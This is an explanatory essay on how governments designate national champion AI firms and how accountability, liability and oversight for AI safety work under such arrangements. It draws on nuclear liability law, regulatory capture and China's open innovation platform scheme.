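# Designated national champion firms and accountability for AI safety

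## What is a designated AI champion, and what does accountability for safety mean?

A national champion is a company that a government favours and expects to lead an industry for the country. Governments have had champions in steel, energy, aircraft and computing, and some now have them in artificial intelligence (AI). More and more governments want AI capacity of their own, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. A government that chooses a champion wants the firm to succeed, because public money or national prestige is at stake. It must also keep the firm's systems from hurting people and, when they do, find out why and hold someone accountable.

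These jobs can conflict, and did long before AI. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the example of officials who oversee oil drilling, whose legitimate goal of increasing the energy supply can interfere with making sure that companies drill safely. For AI, Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes a strict rule that a government that takes a stake in an AI company should offer it no liability waiver and no protection from safety regulation.

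### How a government designates a champion

Governments built the older champions mostly with money and mergers. Britain bought its fourteen largest steel companies in 1967 and merged them into one. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969, subsidised it, favoured it in public purchasing and privatised it in 1994. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) describes both cases. Its background paper finds the general case for champions weak and links many of their failures to "a lack of accountability", meaning that nobody had to answer for bad business decisions. It is not referring to safety.

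AI champions are usually private companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that, of fifteen firms China has made AI champions, ten had no state equity, and the average across all fifteen was 6.17 percent. The Chinese state can also influence firms in other ways, such as through board seats and "golden shares", which are stakes of around one percent that carry a veto over major decisions. A government can therefore have a say in a champion's strategy while owning very little of it, and the share register is little help in working out who made which decisions.

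A designation is an official act that picks a particular firm for a role, by title, contract, licence or agreement. It normally has a date, a responsible office and terms, which can be checked for safety requirements. Many firms lobby by claiming a national importance that no government has given them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects American examples, including the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for his 2018 Senate testimony, which called US technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned against breaking up Facebook.

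The simplest way for a government to designate an AI champion is to give a firm a title. In November 2017, China's Ministry of Science and Technology named four firms to run "open innovation platforms", each a shared AI development platform for one field. Baidu got autonomous driving, Alibaba's cloud division city management, Tencent medical imaging, and iFlytek speech. Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’* described the four as the country's first national champions in AI.

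A government can also designate a champion by awarding it contracts, and can end that role by cancelling them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the US government as choosing which vendors build the AI systems it will depend on and setting the terms of their participation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one such vendor until its dispute with the government. In its lawsuit, it complained that agencies had begun to cancel contracts without notice or a hearing.

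Permits are a less obvious case of designation. A robotaxi permit open to any qualified company does not designate a champion, but a permit combined with the support Wuhan gave Baidu looks a lot like a choice of firm. In 2022, Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to allow fully driverless commercial taxis on public roads when it let Baidu run them. China had no national law at the time on who is liable for such vehicles. According to Cheng and Lim, the city also enlarged the testing zones and promised to help the fleet grow, and Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there by 2024.

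The loosest form is a partnership, or an agreement over computing power. In July 2025 Britain signed a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides undertake to work together to understand what models can do and what security risks they carry, possibly through a new programme for sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies such risks. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and OpenAI describes its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

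One firm can hold several of these. Baidu has both a title and permits. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* states that OpenAI's GPT-4o was already sorting the public's answers to government consultations when the memorandum came out, but also that the memorandum does not prejudge future purchases. A permit can also lead to a title. The retailer JD.com began testing delivery drones in Shaanxi with provincial permission in 2017, and a year later the national aviation authority made it the lead firm of an official pilot there.

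The form of designation matters for accountability mainly because it determines what the state can do afterwards. The state can enforce or cancel a contract, suspend a permit, or withdraw a title. Under a non-binding memorandum, it can only stop cooperating, and the firm is free to do the same.

### What each side gets

The benefits of designation for a firm are easiest to see in China. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an analysis of the platform scheme, lists what the title gave each company access to: road space for Baidu's test cars, city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the courts for iFlytek, and surveillance systems for the image-recognition firm SenseTime. The title also brought official endorsement.

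The data may be worth less than that list suggests. Six years later, Cheng and Lim examined procurement contracts and found that the contracts and regulations tightly control what firms may do with government data, and that companies often train on public, synthetic or in-house data instead. Firms also get financial support, mostly through local subsidies and tax breaks, and can start operating before national approval. The delivery company Meituan flew commercial drone trials in Shenzhen from 2021 under a local pilot scheme and got formal approval from the national aviation authority only in 2023.

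In return, the Chinese state expects the firms to help write technical standards, open their tools to smaller companies and file annual reports. Western governments are less interested in shared toolkits than in seeing what the leading laboratories have built. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with AI systems that companies use internally, describes a possible exchange in which companies would grant the government "targeted visibility" and accept evaluations and oversight in return for privileged access to public resources. This exchange could do more for safety than most of what designations offer because it gives information to someone outside the firm, though how much more depends on what that outsider is allowed to do with it.

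### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words almost interchangeably in everyday English, and arguments about AI often go wrong as a result. Responsibility has the broadest meaning. It can refer to a task that somebody has, such as testing a model before release, or to blame for something that has already happened. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, uses a test for blame that many moral theories share: people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

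Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. A manufacturer can be liable without much blame, as when it owes damages for a defect that nobody there could have found. A minister may lose office over a scandal without owing any money. Thompson adds that calling one official more responsible than another does not imply that they should split the compensation in the same proportion.

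The definition of accountability is slightly reworded from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was worried about the institutions of the European Union and found that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he narrowed it to a relationship with a few parts that can each be checked.

Accountability is a relationship between an actor, which is a person or an organisation, and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's boss. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. Advertising and information given to the general public do not count. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine down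 to an unpleasant television appearance.

Some scholars would call it accountability whenever an actor reports and a forum debates, but others also require that the actor could face consequences. Bovens sides with the second group, because without possible consequences one has only the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need only be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings. Transparency alone is not enough, because posting a safety report on its website doesn't oblige a company to answer to any forum, even though many forums may find the report useful.

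The British memorandum is voluntary, but it can still count under Bovens's definition of accountability, which accepts obligations that an actor has taken on itself. It falls short on the last element of the definition, because it would give the AI Security Institute no power to make OpenAI change anything if the institute learned something alarming through the exchange. Courts and regulators might have such powers under other law, but then the accountability would come from that law.

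Firms that run China's AI open innovation platforms can be fully accountable for progress but barely accountable for safety. Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019), the firms report every year and the ministry can close a platform. This arrangement has an actor, a forum and a consequence, but the annual reports are about the platform's progress.

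Applied to the safety of a chosen AI firm, the definition turns into four questions:

1. Who has the safety duty? This fixes the actor and the conduct that it must explain.
2. Who checks independently? This is the forum, with a condition added.
3. Who can obtain the facts? An explanation is worth little if the forum cannot get behind it.
4. Who bears the consequences?

Bovens uses his own four questions (to whom, by whom, about what and why an actor gives account) to classify arrangements rather than to test them. The word "independently" comes from Thompson's work on oversight, and it matters more than usual here because the state that would check the firm also chose it. The fourth question used here goes a little further than Bovens does. If the firm does not pay for the harm, the victim, an insurer or the taxpayer does.

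### The problem of many hands

The first question is often the hardest to answer after an accident because of what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Suppose, for example, that a city uses an AI system to rank emergency calls by urgency. The developer trained the speech model. The integrator, which fitted the model into the city's dispatch software, chose the urgency score below which callers have to wait. The operator, the ambulance service, cut the night staff who used to listen to the low-scoring calls. The regulator approved the system based on recordings the developer supplied. One night, a man with slurred speech gets a low score and dies while waiting.

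Each party has a defense. The developer had warned the integrator that the model does badly on slurred speech. The integrator had passed the warning on, deep in a manual, and says any other integrator would have chosen the same score. The ambulance service trusted the regulator's approval, and the regulator had tested what was available to it.

Thompson would reject most of these excuses. In his 2017 chapter he argues that ignorance does not excuse anyone who should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. If the integrator is excused because someone else would have done the same, so is every other party, and no one is responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Four parties share responsibility for the man's death, but perhaps only two for the failure to test slurred speech before launch, and those two can be questioned.

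Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that are both described as "many hands" problems. In a responsibility void, none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome. With fragmented responsibility, several people are responsible, each for a different feature of the outcome. Responsibility in the ambulance case is fragmented, and I suspect it will be in most AI accidents, though the two situations may feel the same to the man's family.

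Thompson wrote about individual officials, but the hands in this example are organisations, each with many engineers and managers. Bovens notes that courts and auditors often hold a whole organisation accountable so that they don't have to search for the individuals responsible. With four organisations, they would still have to decide which one to hold accountable.

Thompson proposes settling part of the matter in advance by making someone responsible for monitoring the whole arrangement and correcting its faults, and holding them accountable if they neglect the job. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that the two requirements conflict, because much of the useful knowledge comes from friends on the inside. A champion makes the conflict worse because the ministry that knows the firm best may well be the one that picked it.

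### When the duty is clear and accountability still fails

If the city had ruled beforehand that the ambulance service answers for every ranking, the first question would have a clear answer, but that might do little good. If the call records and the model were on the developer's servers, and the contract gave the service no right to see them, the service could not explain the low score. An inquiry could not tell whether the model was bad or the threshold was badly chosen. The service would take the blame, while the fault would stay in the system and could affect later callers.

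The inquiry might instead get every record it requests and still have no consequences, because the city has no other supplier and the regulator cannot fine anyone. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents, some of them top secret, and published a 567-page report, but it decided not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson finds this political calculation understandable but thinks it had serious drawbacks, including poorer guidance for later officials.

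## Why might choosing one firm make responsibility clearer, and why might it blur it?

The family in the ambulance example faced four organisations, each with an excuse. If the city had picked one champion to build and run the whole dispatch system, the family would have known whom to blame. But the city would also have had less reason to help the family, because it would have staked its reputation on the firm. A government that chooses an AI firm can expect some of both effects, and the terms it sets at the start largely determine which is stronger.

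### One address, with conditions

For anyone with a complaint, the main advantage of a champion is that it is easy to find. A patient or a road user does not have to work out which subcontractor trained which model, and a regulator with an urgent question knows whom to call. But the title alone changes little in law. Suppliers and customers keep whatever duties they had, and the champion can still argue in court that an accident was a supplier's fault. Having one firm to contact helps only if a statute or the contract stops that firm from passing the complaint along.

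Designation also gives the government something to bargain with. A firm that wants data, road space or computing power may accept inspections that a legislature would struggle to impose on a whole industry. The companies that run the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites have a similar bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the department can take over their entire liability for a nuclear accident, which the law limits to $16.6 billion, so the taxpayer would compensate the victims. The department can still fine the companies for breaking safety rules, and directors and employees who knowingly break them can face criminal penalties.

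A government has the most bargaining power before it announces the winner. Afterwards, the other bidders are no longer competing, and the government needs the firm to succeed about as much as the firm needs the government. The two sides may never agree on safety conditions they leave for later talks, so these conditions belong in the original deal.

A government can also threaten to take away the firm's national champion status. Losing an exclusive permit can cost a firm more than any fine, and the government may not need to prove which engineer made which mistake. The threat works only if the firm believes it, and the firm might doubt it because removing the only company that can run a city's dispatch system would also harm the city. A firm that could lose everything after one bad incident also has a strong reason to hide smaller ones. Lesser penalties, such as suspending the service in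 one district, are easier to carry out and give the firm less reason to hide incidents.

### How nuclear law puts liability in one place

A legislature can make clear whom to sue after a particular kind of accident by directing all claims to one named party. Lawyers call this liability channelling, and its best-known use is in nuclear power.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the older of the two main treaties on nuclear liability, explains that victims of a nuclear accident would have great difficulty establishing which of several parties was liable. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in Western Europe, therefore makes the plant's operator solely liable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) page for the *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, the 1963 treaty open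 to the rest of the world, lists much the same principles.

The operator is whichever person the public authority designates or recognises as such, normally the licence holder. A court has to accept that choice, so here the official designation determines who is liable.

Suppose a pump at a nuclear plant breaks because its manufacturer used poor steel, and radiation escapes. A farmer downwind has to prove that the accident damaged the crops, but not that anyone was careless. The farmer can claim only from the plant's operator (or, in some countries, directly from its insurer). The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract expressly allows it. It can also pursue an individual who caused the damage on purpose, but not that person's employer. The operator can avoid liability by pleading war or insurrection, but not a natural disaster or terrorism. It must also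 hold insurance or similar security to cover claims.

The Nuclear Energy Agency gives two reasons for placing all liability for a nuclear accident on the operator. It avoids years of suits and counter-suits, and it conserves insurers' limited capacity to cover nuclear risk. If the pump maker, the architect and the fuel supplier all had to insure against the same accident, their overlapping policies would use up that capacity without benefiting victims.

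There was also a commercial reason for the rule. The IAEA openly acknowledges the wish to spare an "infant nuclear industry" excessive burdens. Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* traces the idea to American suppliers who wanted to sell in Western Europe in the 1950s but would not risk claims there. A 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, recommended shielding suppliers completely from liability, which no other industry had done. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, consider this the major reason for the rule. The rule gave victims a clear defendant but spared some of the richest and most capable companies involved from paying. India partly departed from it in 2010. Victims still had to claim from the operator, but the operator could then recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident.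 India's operators were all state-controlled companies at the time, probably with far less money than the suppliers.

### Who pays when the operator cannot

The 2004 revision of the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires the operator's liability to be at least €700 million per accident. Some countries set no upper limit on liability but still require a fixed amount of insurance. If the insurer goes bankrupt, the state where the plant stands must make up the €700 million. A supplementary treaty adds €500 million from that state and then €300 million from all the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion. Taxpayers therefore back the operator, but only up to a known amount.

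Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance must also cover the supplier, so compensation comes from the same fund whichever company is found liable. This is called economic channelling, as distinct from the legal channelling in the treaties.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. With a small surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether to pay any more. Owners pay at most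 $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the largest test of American nuclear insurance so far. Insurers had cover available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave, and their adjusters advanced living expenses to the families who left. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003. This is good evidence that a named payer can pay quickly, but the accident cost relatively little, and no American nuclear accident has caused public damages above the first layer of insurance. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, with releases from three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service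 puts the limit on the industry's liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion.

Faure and Vanden Borre object that legal channelling leaves suppliers with no financial reason to be careful. The Harvard report had anticipated this and argued that operators, since they pay for everything, would buy only from the suppliers with the best safety reputations. That is a fair reply where operators can choose among several suppliers and judge their work, but a hospital that has to buy from the one AI firm its ministry has approved can't choose.

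They also treat a cap on liability as a subsidy, because the operator does not pay for damage above it. Economists disagree widely about how large the American subsidy was. Faure and Vanden Borre cite one estimate of a total of $111 billion by 1988, and a reply that this was at least four times too high. Both date from before Congress enlarged the fund in 2005.

### Channelling for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying the nuclear liability arrangement to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Only they would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout responds to the complaint about caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any firm pays. In Trout's view, victims would receive more under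 compulsory insurance and a cap well above what the developer could afford than under unlimited liability for a company that cannot pay.

The proposal puts liability on a different party than nuclear law does. An AI developer is more like the reactor supplier, whom the treaties protect, than the company that runs the plant. Trout argues that the companies using a model can do less to prevent accidents as models become more autonomous. This is plausible for a system that acts largely by itself, but much less so for the ambulance service, which had cut its night staff. Channelling always makes it clear who is liable, but the legislature can still choose the wrong party.

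An AI accident is also harder to define than a nuclear one. Nuclear law recognises nuclear damage only when radiation is released. If a ship carrying nuclear material runs aground near a resort and frightens the tourists away, the hotel owners get nothing as long as the cargo stays sealed. AI accidents have no comparable physical sign that can be measured. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance, and a run of wrong diagnoses could come from a bad model, careless doctors or chance. Lawyers would first have to argue about whether the special rules applied. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) still finds nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

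Because victims do not have to prove fault, a case can also end without anyone finding out what went wrong. In the nuclear industry, insurers and plant owners look for safety problems, as does the regulator. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, inspects plants and adjusts premiums for performance, from a 20 percent discount to a 30 percent surcharge. The owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got a utility's chief executive fired by showing the board and the regulator the warnings the company had ignored. Trout expects AI insurers to take on a similar role. The nuclear record gives this some support, although inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades, while an AI company may replace its model within months.

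None of this needs a champion. Nuclear law sends claims to whoever holds the licence, whether a country has one operator or twenty.

### How state backing blurs the lines

A government that has praised a firm, financed it and put its products into hospitals looks bad when one of those products hurts someone. The officials who decide whether to suspend the product may work for the minister who launched it. The government's involvement can also give the firm a legal defence, since US law shields some suppliers from injury claims when the government approved the design.

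Owning part of the firm would give the government a financial conflict of interest on top of the embarrassment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had weighed offering the US government 5 percent of the company. With a stake that size, fines would create little conflict, because the treasury would collect the whole fine and lose only about a twentieth of it through its shares. An order to delay a profitable model would lower the value of the shares without bringing in any money. The conflict would therefore be worst for the orders that prevent accidents.

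Governments can reduce the conflict by having separate agencies promote and regulate the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator with its own budget and authority to stop a product can resist a ministry that wants the product on the market, though the same government usually appoints the heads of both.

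Even a separate regulator can come to serve the industry it is meant to control, which economists call regulatory capture. In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Capture can also happen without bribes. With a single champion, the regulator's staff talk to the same engineers every week, rely on the firm's own test results, and may hope to work there one day.

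AI regulators are especially exposed to this because they depend on the firms for knowledge. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies, and that outside evaluators see a model only at the developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. They compare a proposed standards body, which the industry would fund, to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. If a champion has no rivals, the regulator also can't ask a competing firm whether the champion's claims are plausible.

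On the other hand, a small regulator can get to know one firm's systems much better than it could know twenty. A government that grants a valuable status can also make access a condition of it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models used only internally, so that the firm cannot quietly withdraw either. They also recommend that safety standards be written entirely with money from outside the industry, and that conflict-of-interest rules keep evaluators from using the job as a route to working at an AI company.

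### Who expects to be rescued?

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year without closing, because the state covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect the state to rescue their firm become less careful long before the firm is in trouble.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) also applies the idea to market economies and compares it with other commitment problems. A government would like to promise in advance that it will not help a firm that makes a loss. But once the loss has happened and closing the firm would eliminate jobs and services, helping is often the less harmful choice. The firm's managers can see this too, so they do not believe the promise.

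The state might also cover the cost of an accident. The nuclear treaties specify the state's share in writing and limit it. With a national champion, there may be no written terms, only a general belief that the government would not let the firm fail, in which case nobody can say beforehand who would pay.

That belief is strongest when the government cannot do without the firm. If hospitals, tax offices and the army all use one company's models, the government has to keep the company running even if it would like to punish the owners. This problem is known from bank rescues as "too big to fail", though for an AI champion, size may matter less than how hard the company is to replace.

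AI bailouts are already a political issue, but the campaigners against them worry about a financial crash, not accidents. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out a publicly funded rescue under any circumstances. The argument about commitment suggests that such a pledge would be hard to keep, because the politicians who made it would face a different choice after a crash.

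A more believable plan would save the service and let the owners lose their money. Authorities sometimes do this with failing banks, wiping out the shareholders but keeping the cash machines working. For an AI firm, the government would need to secure in advance the staff, the computers and the legal right to run the models without the old owners. Compulsory insurance would also help, since the firm pays the premium every year, whatever politicians decide later.

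### An illustration: when is safety worth the firm's money?

In this invented example, a firm runs an AI system with a 10 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs 100 million. For 4 million a year, the firm could cut that chance to 4 percent. Its expected annual loss would fall by 6 million, from 10 million to 4 million, so a firm that bears the whole loss would spend the money.

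If the firm expects the state to cover half the loss, its own expected saving is only 3 million. It does not spend, although the precaution is still worth more than it costs. For a firm that bears a share *s* of the loss, spending pays when

0.06 × 100 × *s* > 4, which means *s* > 2/3.

The state does damage here if the firm expects it to cover a little more than a third of the bill, even without a promise of a full rescue.

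Now give the firm a status worth *V* million, which it is certain to lose after an accident. At a half share, spending pays when

0.06 × (50 + *V*) > 4, which means *V* > 16.7, approximately.

A status of fairly modest value can therefore offset the state's generosity, provided the government withdraws it after an accident. If the government would withdraw it after only one accident in four, the status would have to be worth four times as much, about 67 million. If the firm is so hard to replace that the government would never withdraw it, no value of *V* is high enough.

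An insurer could also restore the incentive by cutting the premium by the full 6 million when the firm took the precaution. Real discounts may be too small for that. The careless firm in the example is 2.5 times as likely to have an accident as the careful one, but on the nuclear insurers' scale the worst-rated plant pays only about 1.6 times as much as the best-rated plant of the same kind.

This arithmetic is too simple to predict whether favoured firms are safer in practice, so researchers have to measure that. It ignores reputation, for example. Customers may leave after an accident whatever the government does, and the fear of losing them would have the same effect as *V*. It also assumes that only one firm causes the accident. When several do, each firm's precautions protect the others, and each may wait for another firm to pay for them.

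Some losses are also too large for any firm to pay. A company with assets of 50 million can lose no more than that, so it behaves as if it bore only half of the loss in the example, even if nobody has promised to rescue it. The example also assumes that the firm knows its own odds, but Trout suspects that the most successful AI developers will be those that most underestimate the risks. A firm that estimated both chances at half their true size would expect to save only 3 million, so it would not spend the 4 million even if it had to bear the whole loss.

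## What did China's platform designations require of the chosen firms?

China's Ministry of Science and Technology has published both the terms of its open innovation platform designation and the grounds for closing a platform, which makes these platforms a good place to look for a credible threat to revoke a champion's status. Fifteen companies held the designation by the end of August 2019. Most of the terms concern growth, and about one sentence covers safety.

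### From four firms to fifteen

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The ministry held a kick-off meeting on 15 November that year. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, the government set up an office to carry out the plan with fifteen ministries and departments, and the ministry named the first four firms at the meeting. SenseTime joined them in 2018.

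*China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US National Intelligence University monograph by Richard Uber, explains that officials picked companies because the government was promoting so many small AI projects that it had trouble managing them. A few large firms could recommend projects, plan infrastructure and recruit talent.

The ministry announced ten more firms on 29 August 2019 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* (2019) gives their fields, which complete the list.

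| Named | Firm | Field |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Baidu | Autonomous driving |
| November 2017 | Alibaba | Smart cities |
| November 2017 | Tencent | Medical imaging |
| November 2017 | iFlytek | Speech |
| 2018 | SenseTime | Smart vision |
| August 2019 | Yitu | Vision computing |
| August 2019 | Megvii | Image sensing |
| August 2019 | Hikvision | Video sensing |
| August 2019 | Huawei | Basic software and hardware |
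| August 2019 | Ping An | Inclusive finance |
| August 2019 | JD.com | Supply chains |
| August 2019 | Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity |
| August 2019 | TAL | Education |
| August 2019 | Xiaomi | Smart homes |
| August 2019 | Mininglamp | Marketing |

The ministry's guidance calls for one platform per field "in principle", but SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision all work on computer interpretation of images or video. Benjamin Larsen, in his analysis of the scheme for DigiChina, notes the overlaps and adds that many of the firms compete in one another's fields. If a camera system mistakes a passer-by for a wanted man, he can't easily tell from the titles which firm to complain to, because all four hold one that might cover the technology. However, the overlap gives a regulator engineers at rival firms to consult.

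### What the guidance asks for

The guidance, dated 1 August 2019, sets four criteria for applicants. A company must have technical strength and influence in its industry, be able to offer services to outsiders, commit its own money and staff for the long term, and have a clear arrangement, which others can review, for running the open service.

The chosen company then gets four tasks: research in its field, turning the results into products, providing shared services, and helping small companies and independent developers build on the platform. The shared services include standard test datasets, which come closest to a safety task. If every maker of medical imaging software tested on the same scans, hospitals could compare the error rates. But the guidance lets the company decide what the datasets test, and its own products may be among those tested.

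A company can put itself forward or get a recommendation from its provincial science department. A panel of experts then questions the applicant and weighs the idea behind the platform, the company's abilities, the feasibility of the plan and the likely results of the open service. The process does not require anyone to review the applicant's safety record. State media also explained the choices in terms of the companies' commercial strengths. China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019) lists Huawei for its basic software and hardware and Xiaomi for its smart-home products.

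Some of the panel's members may run existing platforms. They probably understand the technology better than most officials do. But the guidance also encourages the platforms to cooperate and share resources, so a reviewer from Baidu or Tencent may be judging a future partner.

Each company writes an annual summary of its work, which the provincial science department examines and passes on to the ministry. The guidance also makes this department responsible for promoting the platform, helping to spread its technology and supporting it with favourable policies, so the first officials to read any bad news are also charged with making the platform succeed. Companies must also have a system for reporting "important matters", which the guidance does not define. The term would surely cover a fatal accident but might not cover a near miss, which is often what a safety regulator most needs to hear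 about. The guidance does not require anyone to publish these reports.

The guidance addresses safety near the end, where it directs companies to comply with the *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Chinese expert group, and to develop "responsible" AI. The same sentence also calls for them to advance the industry and explore ways to evaluate their own platforms' performance. It sets no test for whether a company has followed the principles and assigns nobody to check.

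The guidance is clearer about who is in charge. Each company will build its platform and "be responsible for" it. But the platform exists so that other companies can use it, and the guidance does not cover what they make with it. Suppose a start-up takes a free speech model from iFlytek's platform, adapts it and sells it to a court, where it garbles a witness's answer. The guidance does not help decide whether iFlytek, the start-up or the court should have caught the mistake. This question will come up more often as platforms succeed in sharing their tools.

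Alibaba may have had a wider duty. Its City Brain software helps local governments run traffic, energy and water supply, and Larsen interprets the arrangement as making Alibaba responsible for ensuring that its partners and developers follow the law on critical infrastructure. Such a duty would resolve the question about the start-up. It would also make a private company supervise other private companies, some of which may be its competitors.

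### The power to close a platform

The ministry will shut a platform if the company can no longer carry out its duties, or if the platform "produces a negative effect on society". An introduction to the English translation overstates this as a right to close any platform at any time for any reason. Still, the second condition could cover a great deal, perhaps including an outage like the one that stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in 2026. The vague wording gives the ministry room to act, but a company cannot tell from it what to avoid.

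The guidance has no milder penalty, such as a warning or a suspension. Closing a platform would hurt the small companies that build on it, so the ministry would have good reason to hesitate even after a serious accident. Closure also would not take any products off the market, because the guidance covers only the platform. SenseTime, for example, could lose its platform and still sell camera software to the same customers.

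There is no public sign that the ministry has ever closed a platform or published an assessment of one. It may have dealt with problems privately, which the reporting system would allow. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every platform behaved well or nobody looked closely.

In 2019 the US Commerce Department put several of the platform companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. According to Uber, they were listed for their part in human rights abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including repression, detention and surveillance. A closure clause does not protect people from harm that the government wants, and the Chinese ministry could hardly treat the companies' part in these abuses as a negative effect on society when the surveillance served the Chinese state.

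The ministry also has general rules on misconduct in scientific work, 科学技术部's *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2020), which it revised with effect from March 2026. They cover companies as well as universities, and departments can jointly investigate a case that concerns more than one department. But the rules are meant to keep research honest, so they suit cases of faked experiments better than cases where a product injures someone.

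### Champions as writers of standards

The platform companies gained influence over the rules for everyone else. Larsen calls them "regulatory stakeholders" because they help shape the regulation of their own fields. A company that provides the tools and interfaces for a field decides in practice how other companies connect to it. Companies and regulators were also jointly responsible for writing standards for pooling data and linking public and private systems.

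SenseTime wanted this role. In an interview after the company became the champion for smart vision, its chief executive, Xu Li, argued that standards would help buyers understand the risks of facial recognition, much as a credit rating does for a borrower. Biometric Update's *SenseTime CEO says technical standards critical for AI industry growth* describes his idea of trust levels, ranging from entertainment at the bottom to financial security at the top. Citing a company statement, *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards* (Ding, 2019) reports that the government put SenseTime in charge of the working group for those standards in November 2019. The group's tasks included making sure people use the technology safely.

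Twenty-seven companies worked on China's first national facial recognition standard, according to Sixth Tone's *27 Companies Drafting China’s First National Facial Recognition Standard* (2019). Tencent and Xiaomi were among them. A national subcommittee for AI standards followed, and its members included SenseTime, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and Alibaba Cloud. Its work includes standards on risk management, according to EqualOcean's *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*.

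There is a good case for letting these companies help write the standard. Their engineers know how often a system fails in poor light, and a standard written without them might require something that nobody can measure. But the companies might set requirements that their own products already meet. Xu's trust levels would be much more useful to a buyer if an independent laboratory assigned them than if the leading supplier did.

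Meeting a standard can also make a product more dangerous, if the standard makes a harmful use work better. IAPP's *China using surveillance firms to create facial recognition standards* reports that the surveillance research group IPVM found Chinese surveillance firms had helped write standards for facial recognition networks under which police could sort people by skin colour and ethnicity. IPVM's Charles Rollet called this "ripe for abuse".

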